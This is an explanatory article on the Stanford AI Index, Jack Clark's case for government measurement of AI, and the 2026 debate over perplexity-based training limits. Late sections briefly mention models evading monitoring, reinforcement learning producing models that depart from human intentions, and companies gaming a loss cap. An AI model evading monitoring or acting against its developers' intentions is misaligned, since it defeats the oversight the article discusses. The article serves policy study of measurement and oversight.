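# The Stanford AI Index and the measurement of AI as policy research

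## Who makes the AI Index and what it contains

The AI Index is an annual report that gathers data on AI: research output, system performance, investment, adoption, education, law and public opinion. A small team at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) writes it under a steering committee of academics and people from industry. The first edition came out in November 2017 and the ninth in April 2026. The report is meant for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index Report* (2025), which came with a separate summary for policymakers, says that they use the Index to inform their decisions.

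### Origins in the One Hundred Year Study

The Index began as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that regularly reviews the state of AI and its effects. Eric Horvitz, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and his wife Mary Horvitz endowed AI100 around 2014. The first AI100 report appeared in September 2016 and examined eight areas of human activity in which AI was already starting to affect city life (*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact*, 2018). These reviews are long essays by experts, published years apart. Russ Altman, the faculty director of AI100, told Stanford News that the project started the Index because it wanted a more continuous set of figures alongside its reviews (*Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*).

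The idea for the AI Index came from Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford. He recruited Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, and Jack Clark, whom MIT Technology Review identified as director of policy at OpenAI. The four hired a project manager, Calvin LeGassick. Shoham wanted the index because "we are flying blind in our discussions about artificial Intelligence," meaning that people were arguing about the technology without the data to judge how much was going on. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) describes a field moving so fast that even experts had trouble keeping track of it.

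The first report covered at least 18 measures in two main groups. "Volume of activity" included papers, conference attendance, course enrolment, startups, venture capital, job openings and media mentions. "Technical performance" covered how well computers could do tasks such as recognising images or proving theorems. The report found that the number of active AI startups had grown 14-fold and venture investment sixfold since 2000, and that AI publishing had grown ninefold in about 20 years. It also included a forum of expert comments to supply interpretation that the data lacked.

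Some of this data was limited. One of the more striking figures, a 45-fold rise in enrolment over 30 years, was for a single introductory course at Stanford. Shoham himself said that the report was still very US-centric, and that he hoped to cover government and corporate investment as well as venture capital.

Despite its name, the AI Index is mostly a collection of separate statistics. Stanford's announcement compared it with gross domestic product and with the S&P 500, which tracks the share prices of large American companies. The comparison is generous, because GDP adds up a country's output in money to give a single figure, while papers, enrolments and image-recognition scores have no common unit. The 2017 report combined trends in academia and industry in one exploratory "AI Vibrancy Index", but otherwise kept its measures separate.

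### The move to HAI, and Jack Clark's roles

The second edition, *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), was the first published under the name of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative, which became the institute HAI. It gave the Index's mission as grounding the conversation about AI in data. The steering committee had grown from four people to nine. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) described the Index as an "independent initiative" at HAI and used three times as many datasets as the year before. It also reported on an October 2019 workshop that brought together more than 150 experts to discuss the problems of measuring AI.

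The 2019 edition came out in December and the next one in March 2021, so no edition is dated 2020. In between, the team surveyed more than 140 readers in government, industry and academia. The readers asked for fuller coverage of technical performance, better data on diversity and ethics, and figures for comparing countries. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) expanded all three.

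Clark has been there throughout, but in different capacities and with different employers. The front matter of the reports, together with the 2017 announcement, gives this record:

| Edition | Clark's listed affiliation | Clark's role |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenAI | Founding member of the steering committee |
| 2018 | OpenAI | Committee member |
| 2019 | OpenAI | Committee member |
| 2021 | OECD, GPAI | Co-director, with Perrault |
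| 2023 | Anthropic, OECD | Co-director |
| 2025 | Anthropic, OECD | Committee member |
| 2026 | Anthropic, OECD | Committee member |

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and GPAI is the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments. Clark is listed under the OECD because of work he did for it. VentureBeat's *Annual index finds AI is industrializing but needs better metrics and testing* introduced him in 2021 as the head of an OECD group. Anthropic is the AI company he co-founded. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) still listed him as co-director. By the time of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had replaced him as co-director alongside Perrault.

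Some sources also call Clark a former co-chair. Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar* used that title for him in 2021, when the report used "co-director". The two titles seem to refer to the same post, and Gil and Perrault signed their 2026 introduction as co-chairs.

### The 2026 edition

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) has nine chapters. They cover AI research and development, how well systems perform, responsible AI, the economy, education, government policy, public attitudes, science and medicine. Science and medicine each have their own chapter for the first time. The appendix on methods and sources starts at page 385 and runs past page 420.

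Seven people do the central work: Sha Sajadieh, the lead and editor-in-chief; Loredana Fattorini, the research manager; three affiliated researchers; and two student researchers. They are overseen by a steering committee of eighteen, mostly academics, with a few members from companies such as Google and JPMorgan Chase. Many more people contributed data, analysis or advice, nearly forty for the medicine chapter alone. The report also discloses the use of ChatGPT and Claude to refine and copy-edit drafts.

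Seven organisations supplied data. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models. GitHub hosts software projects, LinkedIn holds career profiles, and Lightcast analyses job advertisements. Quid searches company and investment records, Zeki tracks technical talent, and the consultancy McKinsey surveys businesses. The team puts the raw data and charts on a public Google Drive. The licence lets anyone share the report with attribution but not distribute altered versions.

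### What the team collects and what it compiles

The AI Index staff do some of their own research and reproduce some charts from other sources, and the balance varies by chapter.

Law is the clearest example of the team collecting its own data. To count state AI laws, staff searched the legislature websites of all 50 American states for bills containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". They counted only bills that became law with the phrase still in the final version. That rule would miss laws that regulate AI under another name, so they also added laws from a specialist tracker, even if those laws didn't contain the phrase. For Congress, they searched the titles and descriptions of hearings, checked by hand that AI was the central subject, and recorded each witness's name, organisation and type of affiliation.

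To count papers on responsible AI, the team scraped the records of six academic conferences for keywords on fairness, privacy, security and transparency. People then checked the papers that matched the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a large language model screened the titles and abstracts of the rest.

Public spending was harder to measure. The staff gathered contract notices from European and American databases and machine-translated them into English. They matched the texts against a dictionary of AI terms, ran classification models over the matches, and manually reviewed awards that scored below 20% for relevance. They excluded Northern Ireland because its procurement site offers no automated access. They also corrected their earlier method, which counted every transaction in an award once any part of it matched. Because agencies had begun adding AI work to grants awarded years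 before, that method counted money spent on other things as AI spending. The new method counts only transactions after a match, which lowers the estimated total.

For the economy chapter, by contrast, firms hold most of the records. To track investment, Quid searches more than eight million company profiles for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and includes companies that have received over $1.5 million in the past ten years. Quid takes its company data from Capital IQ and Crunchbase, so investment figures pass through at least two organisations before reaching the Index team. The figures on corporate use of AI come from a McKinsey online survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries, conducted in June and July 2025. The report puts organisational adoption at 88%, but 38% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

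Some datasets fall in between. For national AI laws, the Index worked with the Digital Policy Alert, a group that tracks digital regulation. The group's software crawls legislative websites in the G20 countries and uses Google's Gemini model to classify what it finds, and the Index team reviews the results by hand.

The source list of *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper on the Index's country comparisons, shows the same division. The team supplies the counts of conference papers, national strategies and laws. Quid supplies all five investment figures, and LinkedIn supplies those on hiring and skills. The team generally collects data itself when the documents are public and compiles data from other organizations when the records are private. A patient outsider could therefore repeat the count of state laws, but would need access to Quid's database or a similar one to repeat the investment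 search.

The job consists largely of writing search terms, deciding borderline cases, checking what software has classified, and working out with suppliers what their numbers cover. Relatively little of it is research that produces theories.

### Five terms

Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, even if the result isn't exact. For example, people could only guess who had been testifying to Congress about AI until the team compiled a list of 425 witness appearances across 107 hearings.

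An indicator is a number that stands for something nobody can observe directly. For example, the 2026 report supports its statement that the United States leads in AI entrepreneurship with a count of 1,953 newly funded AI companies in 2025. The count is an imperfect indicator of entrepreneurship because it leaves out new AI businesses inside established firms.

Monitoring means repeating a measurement to track changes over time. The report lists 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The two figures are comparable only if people recorded incidents in much the same way in both years. For the same reason, the change in how the team counts public spending matters to anyone who has copied a figure from an older edition.

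A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. OSWorld, for instance, tests AI agents on tasks in real computer operating systems. Stanford HAI reported in April 2026 that agents' success rate on OSWorld had risen from 12% to about 66%.

The AI Index includes a composite index called the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which rescales several indicators, gives each a weight and adds them into a single score for each country. Users can change the weights. When Perrault and colleagues introduced the tool in 2019, they called such comparisons between countries "notoriously tricky".

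### Why compiling can count as policy research

The AI Index presents data without recommending policies to governments. Gil and Perrault end their 2026 introduction by inviting readers to explore the data and decide for themselves. It is fair to ask whether the Index is policy research or just a reference service.

The choices behind a number can shape how legislators see an issue, even when the report recommends nothing. The count of AI laws, for example, depends on what qualifies as an AI law, and a different rule would have given legislators a different count to quote. The 2026 report puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. It adds that private figures probably understate China's total spending, because the Chinese government also invests through guidance funds. A legislator who sees only the ratio will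 have a different picture of the competition from one who also reads that caveat, and may well want a different budget.

In Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index* (2023), a committee member from the Hebrew University gave two reasons for making the data available: to ground more debates in facts, and to highlight where data on AI's reach and effects does not exist. Identifying these gaps is also a research finding, since they become visible only when someone looks for the figures.

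The case is weaker where the team mainly passes on a supplier's survey, because the supplier made the important choices and the Index adds selection and context. The report also makes judgements. One of its headline findings in 2026, that responsible AI "is not keeping pace with AI capability", presupposes some view of what pace would be enough. Clark did draw a recommendation from the work. He said in Stanford HAI's *The 2021 AI Index* (2021) that making that year's edition had shown the team that governments needed to invest more in gathering data about AI.

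## Jack Clark's case for governments measuring AI

In early 2021, Clark said that governments needed to gather more data about AI. That August, he and Jess Whittlestone expanded the idea into a full proposal, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). They asked governments to hire people and build tools to measure AI systems, and to repeat the measurements to track changes. Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark was at Anthropic.

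### The 2021 argument

Whittlestone and Clark start from the premise that companies release AI products faster than governments can write rules for them, so officials tend to discover a problem when the product is already in wide use. Their examples are facial recognition from firms like Clearview AI, deepfakes, biased vision and language systems, and recommendation algorithms that radicalise people on sites like YouTube.

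Whittlestone and Clark blamed much of this on poor information. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they mostly convened experts, an approach the two thought was too slow and too ad hoc.

AI researchers were already producing data that governments could use. They scored image-recognition systems on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, and posted many of their papers online for free. The technologies that troubled governments in 2021 had been in research and development for well over a decade, so an official who followed the benchmarks could have anticipated them. Researchers could even use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power, to make rough predictions of how well systems would perform before anyone built them.

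Whittlestone and Clark concluded that governments should build their own capacity to collect and analyse this data. This step needs the most defence, since a ministry could read somebody else's report instead. They argued that an in-house team would measure what policymakers need, build tools that could be reused for later questions, and become technical advisers to the rest of government. Governments could still contract out some of the work, provided they set the objectives and kept the core datasets.

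Under the proposal, governments would test AI systems already on the market for bias, robustness and potential for misuse. They would track research through papers, benchmark scores, computing power, datasets and funding. They would also assess how mature the technology was in a few chosen domains, such as medical diagnosis for Britain's National Health Service or software that recognises the same pedestrian on different cameras.

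One suggested indicator compares scores on ImageNet with scores on harder variants that researchers have made, including one of drawings and sculptures instead of photographs. If scores rise on the original and lag on the variants, systems are becoming more capable without becoming equally reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Another indicator, meant to guide research funding, compares the number of papers in a field with its progress on benchmarks. Fast progress with few papers suggests an opportunity, while many papers with little progress suggest that the field is stuck.

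Whittlestone and Clark listed six uses for the results:

- checking that systems comply with regulation, and checking again after updates
- ranking products publicly, much as the Energy Star label does for appliances
- giving impact assessments a common standard, so that companies don't mark their own work
- comparing countries' AI strengths
- directing research money
- warning early of risks and opportunities

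### Facial recognition as the worked example

In 2018 the Gender Shades project, by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that their performance varied by gender and skin type. IBM responded by updating its system. The audit drew wide attention but was a one-off.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in 2019 with a much larger evaluation, covering more than a hundred facial recognition systems. It found significant demographic disparities and published about 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis. Few academic teams could work on that scale. NIST had also helped to make the earlier audit possible, because Gender Shades built on a dataset and methods that NIST had developed.

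Whittlestone and Clark wanted to move from periodic audits to continuous testing. Vendors keep retraining their systems, so a pass one year is weak evidence about the version on sale the next. They wanted governments to test commercially available systems on existing datasets, without collecting new photographs of people.

Facial recognition is a well-chosen example. It is also easy to measure, because anyone can buy a system and the tester knows the right answer for every photograph. Measuring whether a recommendation algorithm radicalises people, which was also on their list of problems, is far harder. They acknowledged that some effects had no usable measures yet and that governments would have to pay to develop them.

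### Why the AI Index would not be enough

Several organisations were already comparing countries on AI in 2021, and Whittlestone and Clark named the AI Index, which Clark was then helping to run, among them. They objected to relying on such efforts because the hosts usually lack a government's access to data about its own country and can't induce local companies to produce it. They also thought some efforts might not last, since a project at a think tank or company has a less certain future than a function the law requires a government to perform.

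The access objection has held up well. The Index still depends on Quid's commercial database for investment figures, and cannot properly measure what the Chinese state spends through guidance funds. The worry about lifespan looks weaker, at least for the Index, which has reached its ninth edition.

Whittlestone and Clark also acknowledged that a government might set up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and produces information that no decision requires. They recommended starting with small pilots, each tied to a named policy need and to officials who wanted the answer. A government worried about automation could track the use of AI for particular tasks in the economy. One worried about bias could examine who is missing from common training datasets, then pay for new data to fill the gaps. A successful pilot would build expertise and make it easier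 to fund the next one.

### From reading papers to testing models

Clark (2023) stayed close to the 2021 plan in his next statement, *Information Markets and AI Development*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook published that January. He argued that most governments' understanding of AI was getting worse just as large-scale deployment began. He described how AI researchers use benchmarks to regulate themselves informally, and complained in one heading that benchmarks were becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate. He recommended that governments build infrastructure for monitoring AI publications.

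By July 2023 Clark's priorities had changed. The British government had just created a Foundation Model Taskforce with a reported £100 million, and his blog post *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* ranked its possible tasks. He put first the ability to run prompts through any leading model, so that officials could check companies' claims themselves. Next came tests for misuse and for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. He thought government had a particular advantage in testing for misuse, because it could compare a model's answers with classified information. He proposed a staff of fifteen to twenty, mostly engineers and researchers.

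Clark ranked regular reports on the state of the field lower, saying that others, including the AI Index, already wrote them. He warned that too many policy bodies spend their time "producing paper" and that such reports can be "potemkin policy work", which feels like policy analysis to the people doing it but has only a diffuse effect. This is a striking opinion from a leader of the Index. It fits the 2021 fear of a body cut off from decisions, but it is harder to reconcile with the bibliometric pilots in the same proposal.

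Clark also warned that testing is hard. He recalled hundreds of conversations in which policymakers assumed that good tests for fairness or biological risk already existed. A government would therefore learn something even from a failed attempt at testing. If governments could not measure AI, he expected companies to capture their regulators.

Clark has since put more weight on measurement tools. In issue 446 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) endorsed an essay by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that compared AI measurement with carbon dioxide monitoring and COVID-19 testing. He summarized the argument as "measurement unlocks policy". Both wanted better accounting of computing power, cheaper ways to test AI agents, and audit methods that let outsiders verify facts about a company without seeing its secrets. Clark also called for more philanthropic money to build the necessary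 talent and institutions, a change of emphasis from 2021, when he wanted governments to lead.

### What governments have built

Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States announced its own institute the same month as Britain, November 2023, and placed it inside NIST, which runs the facial recognition tests. That institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both bodies test leading models, so they resemble Clark's 2023 plan more than the wide-ranging observatory proposed in 2021.

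These institutes show that a government can hire people who know how to test AI. They are weaker evidence that a public body is stable, since both changed their names, and to some extent their purposes, within two years.

They have also moved beyond the access that Whittlestone and Clark asked for. In a footnote, the 2021 proposal ruled out "privileged access to internal IP" and limited governments to the access an ordinary customer could get. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their public release. Clark had imagined something similar in his taskforce post, with the government allowing a release only after its own experts had tested the model.

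Governments are now coordinating some of this work. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and civil society groups, has called for closer cooperation through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American think tank IFP wants national institutes to develop the technical capacity to verify what AI developers do. Verification became pressing in late 2026, when developers started to discuss limits on their own models.

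### A yardstick from the companies

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common measure of AI progress (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To score it, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

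log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

This average is also called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance,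 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The measure is not directly comparable between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. If the other uses 1,200, its log-perplexity is 0.58, and it appears much closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need to use the same test text.

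Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results.

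In *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the figures behind Kaplan's objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thought a company could cheat with very little effort, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. And a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He suggested tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

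In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress, using models whose weights, the numbers set by training, are public. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, particularly once companies had put all their effort into the other stages of training.

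Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only measure, but weaker against the actual proposal, which always included "other measurements". Neither company has solved the problem of who does the checking, a job Whittlestone and Clark had in mind for governments.

### Whether public data are enough

The same exchange is awkward for the 2021 argument, because it depended on data that only OpenAI had. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the new figures, which covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. An official who relied on public sources would have learned of this in late November, nine months after the change began,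 and only because OpenAI chose to publish.

That official also couldn't have confirmed it, because OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, which outsiders don't have. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact in the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted the test set was small.

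Companies also disclose less about how they build their models than the 2021 plan assumed. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to estimate a model's computing power, for instance, from its research paper, which works only if the company publishes the details. Of the 102 notable models from 2025 that Epoch AI selected for its dataset, 81 came without training code.

Even without the code, a government can buy access to a chatbot and check it for bias, just as NIST tested facial recognition systems. Public data are therefore still adequate for much of what the 2021 proposal says about deployed systems, but not for early warning, because the important events happen inside companies before a release. One of the most important questions is how far AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show this and that the evidence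 has to come from inside AI developers.

In their passage on national security, Whittlestone and Clark accepted that companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London, studied the gaps in government monitoring in 2023, and later proposals have gone further than voluntary sharing. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers. It warns that otherwise a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing that it existed.

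Some American states have taken a step in that direction. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because detailed rules written too early might have missed the real risks. Under the transparency he describes, developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results and report critical incidents. That gives governments more information than published papers do, although the developers still run the tests.

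### How the predictions turned out

Whittlestone and Clark ended by predicting what would happen if governments did not adopt their proposal. They expected "some version" of these outcomes "over the coming years", which is vague enough to be hard to disprove. The predictions are also hard to test because governments have adopted part of the proposal.

One prediction was that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy harmful technology, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. The AI Index's rising count of documented incidents is weak support, because wider use of AI could produce the same rise and the count can't show that more measurement would have prevented any of the incidents. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which found that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments had contributed to recent incidents, as 凤凰网 reported. A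 regulator testing the finished model would struggle to trace a fault back to its training environment.

Whittlestone and Clark also expected the information gap to widen and surprised policymakers to pass "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed" laws. The perplexity figures and the missing training code both suggest that the gap has widened. There is less evidence that policymakers have passed such laws. The state transparency laws address the lack of information by requiring disclosure, which is roughly what Whittlestone and Clark would have wanted.

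The most accurate prediction so far has been that industry would fill the gap by paying for measurement schemes that served its own commercial interests. In 2026 OpenAI proposed the metric for limiting AI, and Anthropic responded with different metrics. Clark has himself built teams at Anthropic that measure its models and their effects on society and the economy.

The motive is harder to establish. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. Both companies gave something up, but each still decides what to measure, which data to use, and when to publish the results.

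## How models are counted, countries ranked and the results used

The AI Index team makes similar choices about its own figures: what to count, which data to use and when to publish. Its October 2019 workshop at Stanford was about what makes these choices hard. Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020), in *Measurement in AI Policy*, drew six problems from more than 40 presentations:

- how to define AI
- how to measure technical progress, when researchers can tune a system to a single dataset
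- how to use publication records to trace AI research and its effects
- how to measure AI's effects on the economy, especially on jobs
- how to measure its effects on society, including human rights and sustainable development
- how to measure the risks of systems already in use

The first problem, defining AI, affects the rest because nobody can count AI companies or papers without deciding what AI is. The economist Susan Athey said in her opening talk that the outcomes people care about can take years to appear, so researchers need a measure that is available now and predicts them. The Index relies on indicators for much the same reason.

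### Counting notable models

One of the most quoted indicators is the number of notable models each country produces in a year. Epoch AI selects these models by hand, looking for advances on the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. Some selection is unavoidable, since GitHub alone hosts 5.6 million open-source AI projects. But the count depends on which models the selectors notice, and Stanford HAI warns that the dataset is not a census.

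A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. A model whose paper has nine authors in California and one in Beijing therefore adds one to both the American and Chinese counts. Who paid for the model, who owns it and where the computers were do not affect the count.

Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database, including old ones, so the Index team has to copy it on a chosen day. For the edition published on April 13, 2026, the team copied it on February 12.

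### The South Korean revision

The 2024 edition listed no notable models from South Korea, a result that The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* (2025) called humiliating. The 2025 edition listed one, Exaone 3.5 from LG AI Research. The original 2026 chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), listed five and ranked the country third. South Korea's science ministry publicised the result the same day, according to The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026).

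The ministry also thought the list had omissions and asked Stanford to check again. On April 23 it announced that the count would rise to eight, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). Four of the eight are from LG AI Research and one each is from Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, according to Digital Today (2026).

LG already had four models in the original chapter, so the three additions must have come from the other companies. All four companies were in a government project to develop South Korean foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The ministry had therefore asked for a recheck that added models from its own programme. The models may well have deserved their places, but a country whose officials don't study the list has nobody with the same motive to look for omissions.

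Stanford took its new snapshot on April 22, and it changed the figures for other countries too:

| Notable models from 2025 | February 12 snapshot | April 22 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong, United Kingdom | 1 each | 1 each |
| Singapore | not listed | 1 |
| Sum of the places listed | 89 | 107 |
| Total number of models | 95 | 102 |

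The country counts in the April column sum to 107, although there are only 102 models, because some models are counted under more than one country. The update added seven models but raised the country counts by a total of 18. Some of the new models may have authors in several countries, and Epoch AI probably also filled in countries for models that were already in the database. The increase of nine in the American count therefore doesn't mean that Epoch AI found nine more American models.

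### What happened to the decline

The new snapshot also contradicts one of the chapter's findings. The original chapter listed 95 models for 2025 and 98 for 2024, so the statement that "fewer notable models were released than the year before" was correct. The revised report lists 102 for 2025 and still 98 for 2024, but Stanford HAI left the sentence in.

It also kept a sentence saying that releases declined "across all major geographic areas". The chart of countries over time labels only the 2025 values, so a reader would need the raw data to check this. A decline in every major area seems unlikely when the total rose, unless the amount of double counting changed a good deal.

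The update shows that the count for the latest year in any edition can be incomplete. In ten weeks, the total for 2025 grew by seven while that for 2024 did not change. Epoch AI seems to have still been adding the most recent models, some of which had hardly had time to collect citations. A small fall in the final year of the chart may only reflect an unfinished count.

Comparing figures from different editions is worse. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Exaone 3.5, Stanford 'AI Index Report' Korea's Only AI Model* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition counted 62 models from 2024: 40 from the United States, 15 from China, 3 from France and one each from four other countries. The 2026 edition counts 98 for the same year. Comparing the US figure of 40 in the older edition with the 59 in the newer one would show growth of almost half, but much of it could come from additions to the database.

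A centre at Fudan University made a milder version of this comparison. It presented American and Chinese counts of 61 and 15 for 2023, then 40 and 15 for 2024, as a shift between the two countries. Both pairs were early counts, so they are more comparable than an early count and a late one. But by these counts American output fell by a third in a year, while the worldwide total in the 2026 edition fell by only 18%, from 119 to 98. It is safer to take all the years from one edition and treat the latest year as provisional.

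### How the Vibrancy Tool makes a score

The notable-model count is also an input to the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the Index's composite index. The 2024 version covered 36 countries and used 42 indicators, grouped into eight "pillars" such as research and development, economy, and infrastructure. The methods paper, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI within a country, and describes a three-step calculation.

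The first step puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

rescaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Rescaling gives the top country 100 and the bottom one 0. In 2023 the United States had 61 notable models and China had 15, so China's rescaled value was about 25 if the lowest country had none.

The second step takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and the third takes a weighted average of the pillars:

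pillar score = Σ (indicator weight × rescaled value) / Σ indicator weights

overall score = Σ (pillar weight × pillar score) / Σ pillar weights

Each weight is a number from 0 to 10. To see how much they matter, suppose that country A scores 60 for research and 20 for policy, while country B scores 30 for research and 70 for policy. The tool's default weights for these two pillars are 10 and 4, which gives:

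A = (10 × 60 + 4 × 20) / 14 = 48.6

B = (10 × 30 + 4 × 70) / 14 = 41.4

Country A is ahead of country B only if research has more than five-thirds of the weight of policy. If the two have equal weights, A scores 40 and B scores 50, so B is ahead, although nothing has changed in either country.

Four senior members of the Index team each assigned weights separately, and the team used the medians as the defaults. Research and development got 10, economy 8, infrastructure 6 and policy 4. Responsible AI, education and public opinion got 2 each, and diversity got 1.

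The weights reflect both how important Stanford's four experts considered each topic and how well the data covered the countries, so they don't show importance alone. The experts thought education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries poorly. Three indicators, including the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills, have a weight of zero for the same reason, so only 39 of the 42 indicators count by default.

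If a country has no data for an indicator, the team fills the gap with the median for that year. This helps countries that are weak in that area and hurts those that are strong. The team kept six countries, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, in the ranking because of their strategic importance, even though they missed its 70% threshold for data coverage. It advises caution with their results.

Because of the rescaling, a country's score on an indicator also depends on the leading country's figure. The South Korean revision illustrates this, assuming that the 2024 weights still applied and the lowest country had no models. If the United States had stayed at 50 models, South Korea's rise from five models to eight would have raised its score on this indicator from 10 to 16. But the same update raised the United States count to 59, so South Korea's score would be 13.6. Notable models make up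 about 3.7% of the overall score, so the revision would add 0.13 points to South Korea's total.

Small differences in score can affect a country's rank. In the 2023 ranking, 0.18 points separated the United Arab Emirates in fifth place from France in sixth. The United States was 30 points ahead of China, but only about nine points separated third place from tenth. According to the methods paper, slight changes in weighting can reorder countries below the top few. Dividing the indicators by population puts Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third.

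### Why Stanford began to publish a ranking

The early version of the tool had no single ranking. Roger Swannell's web page *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* reproduces the team's explanation. They were tempted to include such a ranking, but worried that reducing such different measures to one number could be "highly subjective or skewed", and thought it more responsible to let readers set the parameters themselves.

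By November 2024 the team had changed its mind. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), the Index's project manager, Nestor Maslej, said that stories about which countries lead in AI had become more prominent than ever, but there was little data on where countries stood. He wanted the tool to ground these stories in fact. Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research, said the team made the weights adjustable because people disagree about what defines a country's standing.

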